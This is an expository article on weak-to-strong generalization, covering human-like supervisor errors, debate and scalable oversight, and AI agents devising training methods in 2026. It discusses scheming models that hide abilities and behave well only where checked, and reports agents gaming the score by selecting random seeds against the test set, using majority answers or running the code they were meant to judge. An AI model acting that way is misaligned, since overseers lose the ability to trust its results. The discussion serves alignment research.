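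Burns and colleagues' experiments capture only part of this problem. The student had not learned in pre-training to predict the outputs of small language models, and larger students seemed to have more trouble copying a small model's mistakes. A student with a human supervisor would have been pre-trained on an enormous amount of text by people who make the same mistakes as its supervisor. The researchers say this difference may make today's results look better than they should.

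If the worry is right, we should expect smaller gains under all three explanations. Suppose 90% of the human labels are correct and 10% reflect a popular misconception about nutrition. The concept "what is true" fits 90% of the labels, but "what most people would say" may fit nearly all of them, and the student has learned that concept thoroughly in pre-training. Elicitation could therefore bring out the wrong concept. Filtering would fail too, because the mistakes form a pattern the student already knows. The student might also have little complementary knowledge to learn, since it has read so much of what its supervisor has read.

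The closest experimental evidence is the test that put the supervisor's answer in every prompt, where students recovered almost none of the gap. A real student would have to work out what its supervisor would say, so the test indicates how bad the extreme case is, but not how close human supervision comes to it.

There is some evidence that models' mistakes become more like people's. Goel and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Geirhos and others in which image models trained on more data made more human-like errors. Nakayashiki and Watanabe's results limit how far this holds for models' ordinary behaviour, but they can't rule out the danger. A model that doesn't normally answer like a particular person may still be able to predict that person's answers once training rewards it for doing so.

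Burns and colleagues suggest a direct test in which young schoolchildren supervise today's strongest models, to see whether the results resemble those with small models as supervisors. The children would make human mistakes, of a kind that appears in the training text, and adults could check the answers. But the models would already have read adults' answers to the questions, an advantage that supervisors can't count on when nobody has solved the problem.

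### Whether it is an alignment technique

Researchers disagree about whether weak-to-strong generalization is a method for aligning AI. Some use the name for an effect, in which a student does better than the labels it was trained on. Others use it for an experiment that models a future problem, with the small model standing in for people. Still others apply it to any method that helps a student learn the right thing from poor labels, such as the confidence loss. In the first two senses, it is not an alignment technique, because a technique would have to specify how people produce the labels and how the student uses them, and plain fine-tuning on weak labels does neither in a way that addresses the problem.

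Whether to call weak-to-strong training a technique is partly a question of wording, but it also depends on where the gains come from. If most of a gain comes from abilities the student happened to acquire, the developer benefits from the effect but has little control over it. If the choice of supervisor or the design of the training changes the result a great deal, the developer has something to work on that can fairly be called a technique.

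Ansh, an AI safety researcher writing on the Alignment Forum, proposes combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight, a group of methods that strengthen the supervisor until it can judge a more capable model, for example by having that model criticise its own answers. Scalable oversight improves the labels, while weak-to-strong methods improve what the student learns from imperfect labels, and Ansh sees no reason to keep them apart. In one of his examples, a human rater reads the model's criticism of two of its replies, compares them, and states their confidence in the comparison. A reward model then trains only on the comparisons where the rater was confident, or on all of them with an added confidence term.

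Ansh also gives a practical reason why researchers had kept the approaches separate. A supervisor must be fairly capable to use help from a stronger model, while research on generalization is most interesting when the supervisor is far weaker. The GPT-2-level models in the OpenAI experiments could not have followed a debate.

Ansh is more doubtful about models that deliberately work against their supervisors. Such a student might have an ability and choose not to show it, whereas the elicitation view assumes the student will use whatever ability the labels point to. Researchers can test an oversight method by letting one team replace the model with a hostile copy and asking another team to make the method work anyway. Ansh finds it unclear how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong methods will work on scheming models, though he doesn't consider this a fatal problem. He also thinks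 the test is probably too harsh on many of these methods, since it may let the hostile team shape the model's internals more freely than a real scheming model could.

He also suggests avoiding poor labels for as long as possible. Some difficult fields happen to be easy to check, and his example is the design of secure cryptographic protocols, which has had far more work than AI safety. A developer could train a model there with reliable labels and hope that what it learns carries over to safety research. The model would learn from nearly correct labels, as a ceiling model does, but it would not be trained on safety research itself, so what it learned might not carry over. As Ansh notes, a scheming model could also recognise which field it was working in and behave well only where people can check.

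### Using debate to improve the labels

In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Lang, Huang and Li tested one way to combine the two approaches. The supervisor, Qwen-7B, was close in size to the student, Qwen-14B.

1. Two copies of the large model took opposite sides on whether an answer was correct and argued for three turns.
2. The small model received the question together with the transcript, and learned from correct labels to judge the answer.
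3. The team repeated this with four different debates per question, which gave four supervisors, and averaged their verdicts.
4. The large model trained on the averaged labels.

The hope was that defending a lie is harder than exposing one, so a debate transcript would help the small model even if one side argued for something false.

| Task | Ordinary supervisor | Student, ordinary labels | Student, debate labels | Ceiling model | Share of gap recovered, ordinary labels | Share of gap recovered, debate labels |
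|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 44% | 77% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 51% | 69% |
| Everyday reasoning | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 30% | 57% |
| Chat preferences | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 35% | 70% |

Although the shares are large, the gaps are so small that debate adds at most about one right answer in a hundred. On chat preferences, even the ceiling model barely beats chance, so the 70% means almost nothing. Debate beat two alternatives on every task. In one, a single copy of the large model argued for a randomly chosen answer, and in the other it argued for the answer not selected. Neither alternative clearly beat ordinary training.

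Part of the gain may come from averaging four supervisors, which would remove some of their random errors. Lang, Huang and Li found that four supervisors with different debates did better than one, and better than four that shared a debate and differed only in their fine-tuning. So the variety in the transcripts mattered, though it could have helped by making their errors more independent as well as by adding information.

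The share of the gap is also measured from the ordinary supervisor, which never saw a debate, so the share includes both the improvement in the labels and whatever the student adds to them.

On the elicitation view, debate is a sensible way to bring out the large model's latent ability, because its arguments influence the labels through a judge that has learned the task. On the complementary-knowledge view, debate has a drawback, because a supervisor that uses the student's arguments may come to share more of the student's mistakes, leaving the student less to learn from it. Comparing which test questions each model gets right would show whether this happens.

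### Methods that AI agents found in 2026

Anthropic's work with AI agents tests how far better training methods can take a weak supervisor. Wen and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a pair of small Qwen models (0.5 and 4 billion parameters) and left them to devise methods that would raise the share of the gap recovered on chat preferences. The best method recovered 0.97 of the gap. Many of the methods rely on the student itself, which is more informative than the score.

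One method that scored 0.93 searches the student's activations, without using any labels, for a direction that behaves like a judgement of which reply is better. For instance, the verdict should reverse when the two replies swap places. Nothing in the activations indicates which end of the direction means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the weak labels. It then trains mainly on the weak labels that agree with this direction and gives the rest very little weight. The supervisor contributes only a single yes-or-no choice to the first step, which makes that step almost pure elicitation. The method also discards most of the labels that contradict the student, including any that contain knowledge the student lacks.

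Another, which scored 0.78, estimates how far to trust each weak label. It combines the supervisor's confidence, which answer the student already leans toward, how stable that leaning is when the question is reworded, and whether the two models agree. The student trains on the combined estimate, and the method then recalculates everything with the student's new answers, twice. In principle this could keep the supervisor's knowledge on subjects where the supervisor is reliable, though a high score doesn't establish that it does.

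Anthropic also reports that researchers tried two of the methods on other tasks. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap in checking maths and 0.47 in checking code. The other recovered 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this second method relies heavily on what the student can do without training, which was much weaker for code than for maths. The elicitation view predicts this kind of failure.

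The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 is harder to interpret. The half-point improvement was within the noise. Wen and colleagues say this is because the untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels, and they suspect that a better way of asking for those preferences would have helped. Anthropic's summary describes the method as the agents' most effective one, but the technical report identifies it as the one that estimates trust in each label, which scored 0.78. If the report is right, nobody has tried the top-scoring method on a production model.

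The 0.97 probably somewhat overestimates performance on new data. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and one tactic was to train with many random seeds and keep the best result. Wen and colleagues accept that the test set in effect became part of the development process, which is why the results on maths and code are better evidence.

Agents that worked directly on those two tasks found ways to score well without using the supervisor or what the student knew. One noticed that the most frequent answer to a maths problem was usually correct. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge. Some of these shortcuts also worked on test questions of a different kind from the training questions, so a check on unfamiliar data would not have exposed them. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. People found them by examining the methods. A developer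 would have to do the same on a task without correct labels, but would have no score to raise suspicion.
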